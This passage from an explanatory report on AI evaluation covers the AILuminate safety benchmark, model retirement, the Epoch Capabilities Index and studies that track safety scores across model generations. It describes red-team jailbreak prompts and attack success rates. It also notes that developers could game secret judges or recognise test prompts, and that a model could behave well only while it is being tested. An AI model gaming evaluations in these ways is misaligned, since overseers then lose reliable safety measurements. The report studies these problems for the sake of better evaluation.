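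OpenAI could have stopped relying on the test but continued its own series of scores. Running the 500 existing tasks on each new model and publishing the score with a warning would have taken far less work than the audits. NAEP similarly kept its old trend test running while its main test changed. OpenAI wrote in July that evaluation results inform its decisions about safety and deployment, but it did not name a public test to replace SWE-Bench Pro.

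## AILuminate, a private safety test with replaceable prompts

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public, and models had learned some of the answers. MLCommons, an industry association, tried to avoid this problem with AILuminate, a test of whether chatbots give harmful answers. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret and holds others in reserve to replace them. But it grades each chatbot against the safest small models available at the time, so the same grade can represent different levels of safety in different years.

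### From prompts to grades

MLCommons, which grew out of a group that began running speed tests for AI hardware and software in 2018, released AILuminate in December 2024 with the non-profit AI Verify Foundation. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 24,000 English prompts covering 12 hazards, such as violent crime, suicide, weapons of mass destruction and defamation. Some prompts are direct requests for something harmful, while others use a simple trick, such as claiming to come from an AI safety researcher.

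Half the prompts are for practice and half for official grading, with 1,000 per hazard in each half. MLCommons drew both halves at random from the same pool. It has published a tenth of the practice prompts and supplies the rest on request, but keeps the official ones secret.

The prompts are not entirely human-authored, although MLCommons describes them that way. Three suppliers produced them and had to record whether a language model had generated or translated any part. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists AILuminate among the tests that intentionally use language models to write prompts. Using model-written prompts may favour or penalise some of the systems tested.

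The chatbot answers each prompt once, with no follow-up. A group of judge models then decides whether the answer breaks AILuminate's written rules. MLCommons doesn't reveal which judges it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer that had the judges could filter out every answer they would mark as harmful. It tuned the judges to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so they wrongly flag many harmless ones. Ghosh and colleagues consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty, and in some cases the margin of error covers more than one grade.

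A chatbot's score S is the percentage of its answers that the judges mark as harmful. Dividing it by the score of a reference system gives the ratio that determines most grades:

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | at most 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | from 1.5 to 3 times the reference |
| Poor | 3 times the reference or more |

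Using a ratio cancels some of the judges' errors, since they make similar errors on the reference system. It cancels them fully only if the errors inflate both scores by the same factor. Suppose a chatbot's true score is 0.5% and the reference's is 1%, and the judges wrongly flag another 1% of each system's answers. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the grade drops from Very Good to Good.

### A reference that moves

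MLCommons sets the reference using openly available models with fewer than 15 billion weights. It takes the two that do best on the test and uses the worse of their scores. At least two of these small models are therefore certain to get Good or better.

MLCommons defined the reference the same way at launch in 2024 and in January 2026, but the models that meet the definition can change as better ones come out. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to become safer over time, which would raise the standard for everyone.

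Suppose the reference gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts and a chatbot to 1.2%. The ratio is 0.6 and the chatbot's grade is Good. Two years later, better small models have lowered the reference's rate to 0.8%, so the unchanged chatbot has a ratio of 1.5 and gets Fair. If its developer releases a successor that gives half as many harmful answers, 0.6%, the ratio is 0.75 and the successor gets Good. That is the same grade the original chatbot got two years earlier, so the grades alone don't show the improvement.

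Only the Excellent grade has a fixed threshold. If the reference score ever falls below 0.2%, any chatbot with half that score or less will qualify for Excellent, so none will be able to get Very Good.

A moving reference helps a buyer who wants to know whether a chatbot is about as safe as the alternatives. To find out whether chatbots are getting safer, people need the percentages behind the grades, for both the reference and the chatbot.

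The English and French results are similarly hard to interpret. Google's Gemma 2 9B got Very Good in English and Good in French, according to the English and French versions of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. Mistral Large with an output filter got Good in English and Very Good in French. The grades alone don't show whether these differences come from the models' behavior, the prompts or the reference scores.

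The reference has had little opportunity to change so far. In September 2025 the English results still covered only 15 systems, all from 2024. The three systems with French grades in January 2026 also dated from 2024. These results don't include successive model generations from any developer, so they can't show a trend.

### The plan for replacing prompts

In April 2026 MLCommons announced the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, a plan for keeping the test useful as models improve. It has seven main parts:

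1. **Statistics for each prompt.** Using item response theory, MLCommons estimates how difficult each prompt is and how well it separates safer systems from less safe ones. It also looks for prompts that duplicate one another.
2. **Retirement.** MLCommons replaces a prompt when it stops telling systems apart, for example because almost all of them pass. The statistics determine the timing, with no fixed calendar.
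3. **Rebalancing.** After each change, MLCommons checks the coverage of the 12 hazards, the spread of difficulty and the variety of language. Any gaps determine what writers produce next.
4. **New contributors.** Staff, volunteers from member organisations, members of the public and hired specialists can all write prompts once they have qualified.
5. **Human review.** Qualified people decide cases in which the judge models are unsure. MLCommons also plans to report how much of the prompt set people have checked.
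6. **Provenance records.** Each prompt has a record of who wrote it, when, by what method and why MLCommons included it.
7. **Access agreements.** AI companies agree to accept the harmful prompts, which would otherwise set off their systems for detecting abuse.

Some of these parts create new risks. Volunteers from member organisations could include employees of companies whose chatbots MLCommons grades, and every additional writer knows some of the secret prompts and could leak them. If that happened, the provenance records would at least let MLCommons find and withdraw that writer's prompts.

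The access agreements should stop filters from blocking the prompts, as they did with GPT-5.5 in *AIR-BENCH Live*. But the agreements could also help a company recognise the test and record the prompts or treat them differently. Under MLCommons' rules, the system a company advertises must have the same weights and safety features as the one tested. MLCommons can permanently ban a system for violations, although it relies partly on developers' declarations to detect them.

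In the announcement, MLCommons said that it was building the first working components during 2026 and that a paper with the technical details would follow. The private testing, the reserve prompts and the judge models already existed. In June, MLCommons still listed the safety test as v1.0, with the same number of prompts. In September, its website menu had no entry for the stewardship system. There is no public evidence that any prompt has been through the new process.

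### Prompts that every chatbot passes

A prompt is of little use for ranking systems once they all respond to it the same way, but it may still be important for safety. If every chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the test should keep that prompt, because a later model might not refuse.

Prompts that don't separate systems could make up most of the test. Suppose MLCommons tests 15 systems, and each has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 pass a given prompt is 0.99¹⁵, or 86%. A strict rule against such prompts would then remove more than 10,000 of the 12,000 official prompts.

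Replacing prompts would also change the scores. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 20 of the 1,000 prompts for one hazard, or 2%. MLCommons then retires 500 prompts that every system passed and replaces them with prompts as difficult as the other 500. The chatbot will now fail about 40 prompts, so its score doubles to about 4% even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

The ratio protects against this if the reference models' scores also double, because the chatbot's ratio then stays the same. This works only if MLCommons runs the same reference models on both versions. The Excellent grade lacks this protection because its threshold is a fixed percentage.

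The statistics may be unreliable. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI test results often differ from the human test data the standard methods were designed for. NAEP can estimate a question's difficulty from thousands of students, but only 15 systems had AILuminate grades in English in 2025.

MLCommons could get better estimates by running many more models privately. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute applied item response theory to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. They report that a model's answers to 1% to 3% of the questions were enough to predict its performance. This is encouraging, but a prompt that distinguishes between weak models may not distinguish between the leading ones.

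### Anchor prompts and old reference models

If MLCommons replaces prompts, it needs a way to link the new version of the test to the old one. NAEP does this partly with anchor items. MLCommons doesn't mention anchor prompts in its announcement, and no published rule requires it to keep any.

The closest thing is MLCommons' commitment, in the appendix to the paper by Ghosh and colleagues, to add new prompts periodically and compare results on new and old ones to find out whether the old ones have leaked. That comparison requires keeping some old prompts in use, and MLCommons could also use them as anchors. But the longer a prompt stays in use, the more opportunities it has to leak. When MLCommons tests a chatbot on its developer's own servers, the developer receives the prompts. If the anchors leaked, newer chatbots would look safer than they are.

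A difference in scores between old and new prompts doesn't prove a leak either, because the new ones may be harder, as SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were. Suppose a 2026 chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of the old prompts and 3% of the new ones. MLCommons could find out why by running both sets on a model whose training ended before the test existed. If that model's rate of harmful answers also triples, the new prompts are harder.

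The original reference models would suit this purpose. Their weights are openly available, so no developer can withdraw copies that MLCommons has kept. MLCommons could run the 2024 pair on every new version of the test and publish two ratios for each chatbot, one against the current reference and one against the 2024 pair. This would cost little, but two small models are a weak basis for linking versions, since revisions affect some models more than others.

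MLCommons' rules on old versions discourage a long public series of results like that of NAEP's trend test. Anyone who publishes a result from a replaced version must label it "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". MLCommons allows new results from an old version only for internal development, or in scientific publications that also report results from the newest version. The rules do stop developers from advertising a good result on an outdated test.

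According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, every official score belongs to a numbered version, and release notes will record changes to the prompts. The numbering has been inconsistent. MLCommons introduced the French test as v1.1 in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), but in January 2026 the French results page labeled it v1.0 and described it as a test in English.

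### BenchRisk and the longevity score of 75

MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a system for rating benchmarks, as evidence that AILuminate will last longer than other tests. McGregor and colleagues used it to assess 26 benchmarks. They identified 57 "failure modes", ways a benchmark could mislead its users, and 196 steps that reduce the risk. BenchRisk scores each benchmark from 0 to 100 in five areas, including longevity.

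The score depends on how serious each failure would be and how likely it is. For example, developers can learn to pass a test if they can run it as often as they like. BenchRisk gives this problem a severity of 0.8 and starts with a likelihood of 1, so the risk is 0.8. MLCommons doesn't offer the official test on demand, which cuts the likelihood to 0.3 and the risk to 0.24. AILuminate earns the difference, 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up such points and converts the total to the 100-point scale.

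AILuminate scored 75 for longevity, the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52, and no other benchmark scored above 28. The median was about 5. Most of the others are academic benchmarks with public data, which lets other researchers repeat the work but lowers their longevity scores.

BenchRisk and AILuminate are closely connected, although MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent. BenchRisk's developers scored an early version of AILuminate first, and they worked on the first two rounds inside MLCommons' working groups. At least six of BenchRisk's eleven authors, including McGregor, also co-wrote the AILuminate paper. The AILuminate team entered the answers for its own benchmark, and the BenchRisk team confirmed them. McGregor and colleagues disclose these connections and acknowledge that their method may favour the benchmarks they scored first.

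AILuminate probably deserves to rank above public tests on longevity, because anyone can see that its official prompts are not published. Its score of 75 is much less certain. The score measures precautions rather than how long the test has stayed useful, and McGregor and colleagues say there are too few long-lasting benchmarks to check whether such scores predict longevity.

A private test can still leak information through its scores. Competitors submitted about 10,000 entries to the private ARC-AGI test over four years, and each score revealed a little about the hidden tasks. The test's creators came to suspect that systems had become overfitted to it. MLCommons limits official runs of AILuminate, but it also offers an online practice test that uses the same secret judges. A developer could use the practice test to learn what the judges accept without seeing any official prompts.

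### Checking a secret test

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. OpenAI's engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read its tasks. With AILuminate, even a developer whose chatbot gets a poor grade can't see which official prompts it failed. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* that without results for individual questions, nobody can assess whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

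MLCommons replies that its methods can be open even though the prompts are private. It promises documented criteria, decisions that others can audit and public rules for replacing prompts. Its testing software is open source, and researchers can examine the practice prompts. The practice and official prompts came from the same pool, so a fault common in one set is likely to be common in the other.

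This is a reasonable answer for v1.0, but it will weaken if MLCommons replaces the official prompts but not the practice prompts. It also doesn't help anyone check the judges, which Ghosh and colleagues consider the main source of error. MLCommons could publish each prompt when it retires it, along with every system's answer and the judges' verdict on it. NAEP already releases some of its old questions. MLCommons owns its prompts and has reserved the right to publish them.

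### A trade association that grades its members

MLCommons has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for trade associations. Such associations typically rely on members' fees, and companies could also sponsor AILuminate. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this arrangement provides more resources and steadier development than universities could alone. But membership is voluntary, so the test has no guaranteed income, unlike the plankton survey with its ten-year government contract.

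Some of the companies that help run the test also have their own models tested. Its developers include staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate, an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*. Peter Mattson, MLCommons' founder and president, is one of the working group's three chairs, and the AILuminate paper lists his affiliation as Google. The other two chairs work at universities.

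MLCommons answers that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that it develops the test through an open process, and that several outside suppliers wrote the prompts. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive" for companies to cheat. That is too optimistic, because a good safety grade can help sell a product in the short term. Competition between members is a better safeguard, because each has reason to object if the test favours a rival.

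Competition does less to prevent a scale that is too generous to everyone. All the members benefit if buyers think chatbots are safe, and the grading rule guarantees that some models will get Good no matter how unsafe the whole field is. But the published grades are not especially flattering. None of the 15 systems in the English results got Excellent, and two of Mistral's got Fair.

Companies can also keep their systems out of the published results. Systems from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA met the requirements for the French test, but MLCommons left them out because the companies either prohibited testing or asked it to omit the results. It doesn't say which reason applied to which company. If companies can withdraw after learning how they did, the published grades will make the field look safer than it is. A developer could also publish good grades for several years and withdraw when a new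 model does worse, so the record wouldn't show the decline.

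## Comparing old and new AI models when tests change or models are retired

To compare an old model with a new one after a test has changed, testers have to know about the change and still have access to the old model. Without that access, they have to rely on other models' results.

### Version numbers

The UK AI Security Institute hosts Inspect Evals, a collection of more than 200 tasks for Inspect, the software to which METR moved its tests. Each task has a version such as 3-A. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* requires contributors to raise the number when a change, such as a new prompt, different questions or a correction to the scoring, could give the same model a different result. They raise the letter when a change affects only how people start the task from their own programs. For example, renaming a setting from "max_toks" to "max_tokens" would break old scripts but wouldn't alter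 any model's score. Neither the number nor the letter ever goes back to an earlier value, so 1-C can become 2-C but not 2-A. Contributors also have to describe each new version in a changelog.

MLE-bench, in which models enter past machine-learning competitions, went from 3-A to 4-B in February 2026. Contributors had raised the time limit for each attempt to six minutes, and a model with more time may do better. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* imagines a tester who ran GPT-4o before the change and GPT-5 after it. The scores are invented:

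| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

Comparing GPT-4o's 90.9% with GPT-5's 95.5% suggests a gain of 4.6 points, but the longer time limit may account for some or all of it. The tester can backfill by running GPT-4o on version 4, which gives a gain of 3.5 points, or freeze the test by reinstalling version 3 and running GPT-5 on it, which gives a gain of 3.1 points. The standard errors in the example are between 4 and 7 points, so neither gain would be good evidence that GPT-5 is better.

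Backfill makes more sense if the old version of a test had faults, but the tester has to rerun every old model in the comparison. Freezing the old version requires rerunning only the new models, though it keeps the old faults. Freezing can also become impossible if part of the test is no longer available. A week before the change in time limit, MLE-bench dropped a competition about right whales for this reason, and reinstalling older software won't bring it back. Changes by a model's developer can also break an old test. Many tests fix a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are. Anthropic's recent models return an error if a tester sets the temperature to zero, so an old test that does this can't run on them unchanged.

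A change in a test's version number shows that results may differ, but not by how much. The number also tracks only changes to the test. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* treats any two results with the same version number as comparable, but they may not be if the provider changed how it runs the model between the two runs.

### How long old models stay available

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it withdraws a public model. It withdrew Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's full name, and is due to withdraw Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2027. Anthropic acknowledges that withdrawals cause researchers to lose access to models they need for comparative studies.

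OpenAI promises six months' notice before it shuts down generally available models, although its schedule shows that it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on 11 December 2026.

Cloud companies that sell the same models can retire them on different dates. In March 2026, an automated answer on Microsoft's help forum (Microsoft, 2026) gave 5 February 2027 as GPT-5's retirement date on Microsoft's cloud. If that date still holds, testers there have eight more weeks.

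To backfill results, a tester has to finish the new version of a test and run the old models on it before they become unavailable. METR managed this for only two models when it revised its tasks.

Requests for a retired Claude model fail, so the tester knows that it is gone. Google sometimes redirects requests for a retired model to a newer one. Since 8 October 2026, it has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 3.6 Flash. This keeps customers' products working, but it could ruin a backfill. If a tester runs 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash on a revised test to find out whether the newer model is safer, both sets of answers will come from 3.8 Flash. The scores will be almost equal, and the tester may conclude that the newer model is no safer.

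Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for only eight weeks. Google can withdraw its most capable models about as quickly. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and described it as its most capable model, but will redirect requests for it from 15 December. In September Google said it would keep serving the Gemini 2.5 models until further notice, but by December it was redirecting requests for two of them, 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash.

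### Preserved weights and open models

A company can withdraw a model and still keep its weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap, but the cost of keeping models available to customers grows roughly in proportion to their number, which is why Anthropic retires them.

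In his blog post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's promise but noted that it lasts only as long as the company does. He suggested that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes. OpenAI's retirement schedule doesn't mention preserving weights.

Stored weights are useful for comparison only if somebody can run and test the model. Anthropic hasn't promised outside evaluators this access to its retired models, with one exception. Claude Opus 3 was released in March 2024 and retired in January 2026, but paying users can still talk to it, and researchers can apply to use it through Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic says it will grant access liberally, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* makes no such commitment for later models. Anthropic chose Opus 3 largely for its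 character and its popularity with users and researchers, but evaluators with access can still use it as a fixed reference point from 2024.

OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Developers could instead run new tests on their stored models at an evaluator's request, which would be cheaper. The evaluator would then have to trust the developer's results and, if the test is private, share the questions with the developer.

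A model's weights alone may not be enough for a safety test, because a product's refusals can come from a separate filter. This happened when GPT-5.5's provider blocked every prompt in *AIR-BENCH Live*. If the developer keeps the weights but not the filter, nobody can measure how safe the original product was.

Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so testers can keep using it after its developer retires it. This makes such models attractive as permanent references, but their results can still change. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a Stanford collection, and compared the results with the official scores question by question. On one test, a change in data-processing software had reordered the source data, so the rerun used different examples. On another, the official records for one model contained blank answers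 that scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low but positive scores. On a third, about 92% of scores matched, and randomness in the models' answers could explain the rest.

The choice of evaluation software can change a model's score substantially. Batzner and colleagues cite two published scores for the open model LLaMA 65B on the knowledge test MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, which came from different software. Anyone who keeps an open model as a reference therefore also needs to keep the software, the exact questions and the original answers.

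Testers can run an open model on both the old and revised versions of a test to measure how much harder the revision is for that model, but they can only estimate how a withdrawn model such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored on the revised version.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI estimates how models compare even if they never took the same test. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 tests on one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the two-parameter model from item response theory that NAEP applies to questions, but with a whole test in place of each question. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a model's expected score as

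score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is the test's slope, which corresponds to a question's discrimination. With a slope of 1, two tests of difficulty 0 and 3 would give these scores:

| Capability | Test of difficulty 0 | Test of difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |
| 5 | 99% | 88% |

Now suppose we don't know how much harder the hard test is. An old model, since withdrawn, scored 50% on the easy test, and a new model scored 73% on the hard one. Neither model took both tests. We can't tell from these results how much better the new model is, because the hard test might be only slightly harder.

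A third model that took both tests can be used to compare the old and new models. If it scored 95% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one, its capability is 3 units above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 3 units harder. The new model's capability is 1 unit above the hard test's difficulty, so it is 4 units more capable than the old model.

The index depends on having enough models with scores on several tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests. That is 19% of the scores there would be if every model had been given every test. The paper left out models with results on three tests or fewer.

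Scores near 0% or 100% are poor for linking tests because small changes in them greatly change the capability estimates. If the third model had scored 98% on the easy test instead of 95%, its estimated capability would have been 3.9 instead of 3. The hard test would then look 0.9 units harder, and the new model's estimate would rise by the same amount. For a model that scores 80%, an error of 3 points changes the estimate by only 0.2 units. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for differences between tests.

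Tests of equal difficulty can have very different slopes. Epoch AI puts the programming test WeirdML and the reasoning test ARC-AGI at the same difficulty, 145.4 points on the index. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 index points for WeirdML but only 13 for ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability near 145, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of abilities.

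### How the index changes over time

As with NAEP's questions, Epoch AI's scale has no natural zero, and its unit is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the zero and the unit by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

Old values can move when Epoch AI recalculates the index, because it estimates all the models and tests together. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's value may shift slightly even if its own results haven't changed. Suppose the estimates before conversion are 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3 for GPT-5 and 3.5 for a newer model. The newer model's value on the index is then

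130 + 20 × (3.5 − 2) / (3 − 2) = 160.

If new results raise the estimate for GPT-5 to 3.1 and don't change the other two estimates, the newer model's score falls to 157. When the index was new, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so even a 3-point shift could matter.

Anyone comparing two models should therefore take both values from the same calculation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) departed from this when it extended the series back to March 2022 by adding a GPT-3.5 value from an earlier calculation. That one value is unlikely to have changed the main conclusion, because METR's time horizons and a separate index of mathematics tests also showed faster progress. Epoch AI has also changed its method since the 2025 paper, which used least squares. The current index uses Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for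 each model.

The scale's two reference models are also being retired. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and GPT-5 is about to leave OpenAI's own service. Their existing scores still fix the scale, and Epoch AI has said it may revisit its choice of reference models. But once both are gone, nobody outside the companies will be able to run them on a new test or check a doubtful old score. NOAA, by contrast, can remeasure its primary standards every two or three years. An error in GPT-5's old results would stretch or shrink the whole scale, so Epoch AI would do well to add some open-weight reference models that it can rerun.

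### What linking can't correct

The index counts memorised answers as evidence of ability. If a leak raises one model's score on one test, that model's other results will dilute the error. A leak does more damage if it affects the models that link two tests. In the earlier example, the third model might have scored 98% on the easy test because it had memorised some answers. Every model that took only the hard test would then appear 0.9 units more capable than it was. Old public tests have had the longest time to leak, so such errors are likely to exaggerate progress.

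Selective reporting can also raise the scores, since developers may publish only their best results. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

A single number also can't show that models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified but worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The single number still works fairly well on average, explaining about 81% of the variation on tests with more than 40 scores.

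The choice of tests can change the apparent pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis found that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures but not the fourth, which used only WeirdML. In WeirdML, models get five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, so its analysis may have missed a change in pace.

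Epoch AI says a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, at least in theory. *General capability* objects that these equal steps come from the statistical model's assumptions. If a 10-point gain is harder to achieve at 150 than at 110, progress would be accelerating even when the chart shows a straight line.

These limits matter for safety decisions. Anthropic used its own version of the index in its risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration in simulated data. When all models began to improve twice as fast, it usually detected the change within two or three months, but it raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

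Testers can't simply add tests of refusals or honesty to the index, because a more capable model doesn't necessarily refuse more harmful requests. They could build a separate scale for refusals, but they would first have to show that their tests all measure the same tendency, since a model may refuse to help with weapons and still give dangerous medical advice.

### Archives of question-level results

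Ho and colleagues used average scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, if someone split a test into two similar halves, the two halves together would have nearly twice the influence of the original test on the index, even though the models had answered the same questions.

Keeping results for each question can also make some comparisons with retired models possible. Suppose a retired model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, and testers later remove 20 faulty ones. From the total alone, they can tell only that it got between 40 and 60 of the remaining 80 right, or 50% to 75%. If archived results show that it got 5 of the faulty questions right, its score on the other 80 is 55, or 69%. If the archive also includes the model's answers, testers can regrade them with a new judge model. But they can't find out how the retired model would have answered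 a new question or used a longer time limit.

The largest archives are recent. *Every Eval Ever* provides a common format for results and a public database that uses it. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 tests. Each record has fields for who ran the test, how they accessed the model, what settings they used and how they calculated the score. Question-level results are optional. Maintainers don't edit records after accepting them, and they handle corrections and retractions separately. Both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B can therefore stay in the database, along with the information that explains why they differ.

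Many of the fields are empty. About 71% of the records come from alphaXiv, a website for research papers, and papers often leave out the settings. About 98% of the results don't identify the service that ran the model. Archiving a score can't make it comparable with others when these details are missing.

Jiang and colleagues go further in a 2026 proposal that everyone who publishes AI test results should release the questions, the conditions, the models' answers and the score for each answer, whenever law and ethics allow. To show that this is practical, they built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Coverage is uneven, with 11 to 252 models per dataset.

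Publishing the questions would ruin a private test such as AILuminate. Its maintainers could instead give each question an ID number and publish only whether each model passed it. Outsiders couldn't regrade the answers, but they could recalculate scores after a question was withdrawn and link versions of the test through the questions that remained.

Batzner and colleagues describe such archives as a public good that everyone needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone. Volunteers from universities, companies and non-profits contribute to Every Eval Ever, core maintainers settle disputes, and Hugging Face hosts the database. Major contributors can become co-authors of papers, which rewards researchers more for starting an archive than for maintaining it ten years later. Jiang and colleagues likewise write that collecting and updating the data is too much work for any single research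 group. They hope a community will do this for OpenEval, but have only outlined how it might govern the archive.

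## Safety scores followed across successive models

The Epoch Capabilities Index tracks what AI models can do, but far fewer studies track how safely they behave. Two 2026 studies asked successive models from the same developers the same questions, and the newer model often did worse.

### Twelve open models and five benchmarks

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a safety score for one model still holds for its successor. They tested three successive models from each of four open-weight lines: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. The five benchmarks covered truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and refusals. Each model answered the same 200 questions from each benchmark under three prompt templates, for a total of 180 evaluations and about 36,000 scored answers.

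Scores moved up or down by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one model to the next. The newer model scored lower in 19 of the 40 comparisons. Qwen's truthfulness score, for example, rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

Even two equally good models would score somewhat differently, because they would get different questions right. To estimate how much, Fan and colleagues pooled the three generations' results for each line, benchmark and template, then simulated three models that each had this pooled chance of answering correctly. The average difference across 5,000 simulations was 2.2 points, and it exceeded 3.3 points in about one simulation in a thousand.

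The simulation treats a model's answers under the three templates as independent, but a model that gets a question right under one template often gets it right under the others. If the extra templates added no information, the simulated difference would be √3 times larger, or about 3.8 points. The observed difference is still twice that.

The result also held in several checks. Leaving out any one benchmark or model line kept the average between 6.4 and 9.4 points, and counting unreadable answers as wrong raised it to 8.9. Some newer models were also larger than their predecessors, and one Yi "generation" was just a bigger model released at the same time. Comparing only models of equal size gave an average of 7.7 points.

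Fan and colleagues' results are good evidence that a safety score doesn't carry over to the next model, but weaker evidence about whether these model lines became safer. No model had more than 12 billion weights, and four of the five benchmarks were modified versions of the published ones. The researchers also kept only totals, so nobody can recheck the results question by question.

### The same attacks on two generations

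In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave the same 726 prompts to four commercial models and later to their successors. Twenty-six red-teamers wrote the prompts to try to get harmful answers, half of them with pictures and half in text alone. Human raters scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it. They produced 82,256 ratings across the two phases.

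| Older model | Attack success | Newer model | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | GPT-5 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B | 62% | Pixtral Large | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 39% | Qwen Omni | 34% |

These rates come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o (4% to 7%) and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (under 3%). Both sets of figures show that attacks on the two companies' models became more successful, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

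The prompts stayed the same, but the group of raters changed from seventeen people in the first phase to twelve in the second. Ford and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate and correct for each rater's severity, although the calculation did not fully converge.

The correction made comparisons between generations much less precise. When the researchers compared other models with GPT-4o, the standard error was 0.06 to 0.07 for models in the same phase and about 0.24 for those in the later phase. Raters' severity had a standard deviation of 0.60 on the same scale. If nobody took part in both phases, the change of raters alone would contribute

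√(0.60²/17 + 0.60²/12) ≈ 0.23,

which is nearly all of the later standard error. GPT-5's rise on prompts with pictures was 1.42, or about six standard errors, so chance differences between raters are unlikely to explain it. A systematic difference, such as better training for the second group, still could. The second group could have tested for this by rating some of the first phase's answers as well.

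The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often. A refusal gets the lowest harm rating, so a model that refuses almost everything will look very safe. Part of the increase in successful attacks may be a side effect of making the models more willing to help.

### Why behaviour is harder to track than capability

Newer models usually score higher on capability tests, so testers have reason to check the test when scores fall unexpectedly, as they did when NAEP reading scores dropped in 1986. Safety scores can plausibly rise or fall. Nearly half of the changes that Fan and colleagues measured were for the worse, and in the earlier study of rule-breaking by AI agents, misconduct rose in four of nine newer models. A change of 8 points therefore doesn't look suspicious, and a fault in the test may go unnoticed.

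Scoring is harder too, because deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment. A model that recognises a safety test can also pass by behaving well until the test is over, whereas on a coding test it would still have to write the code.

### Judge models that disagree

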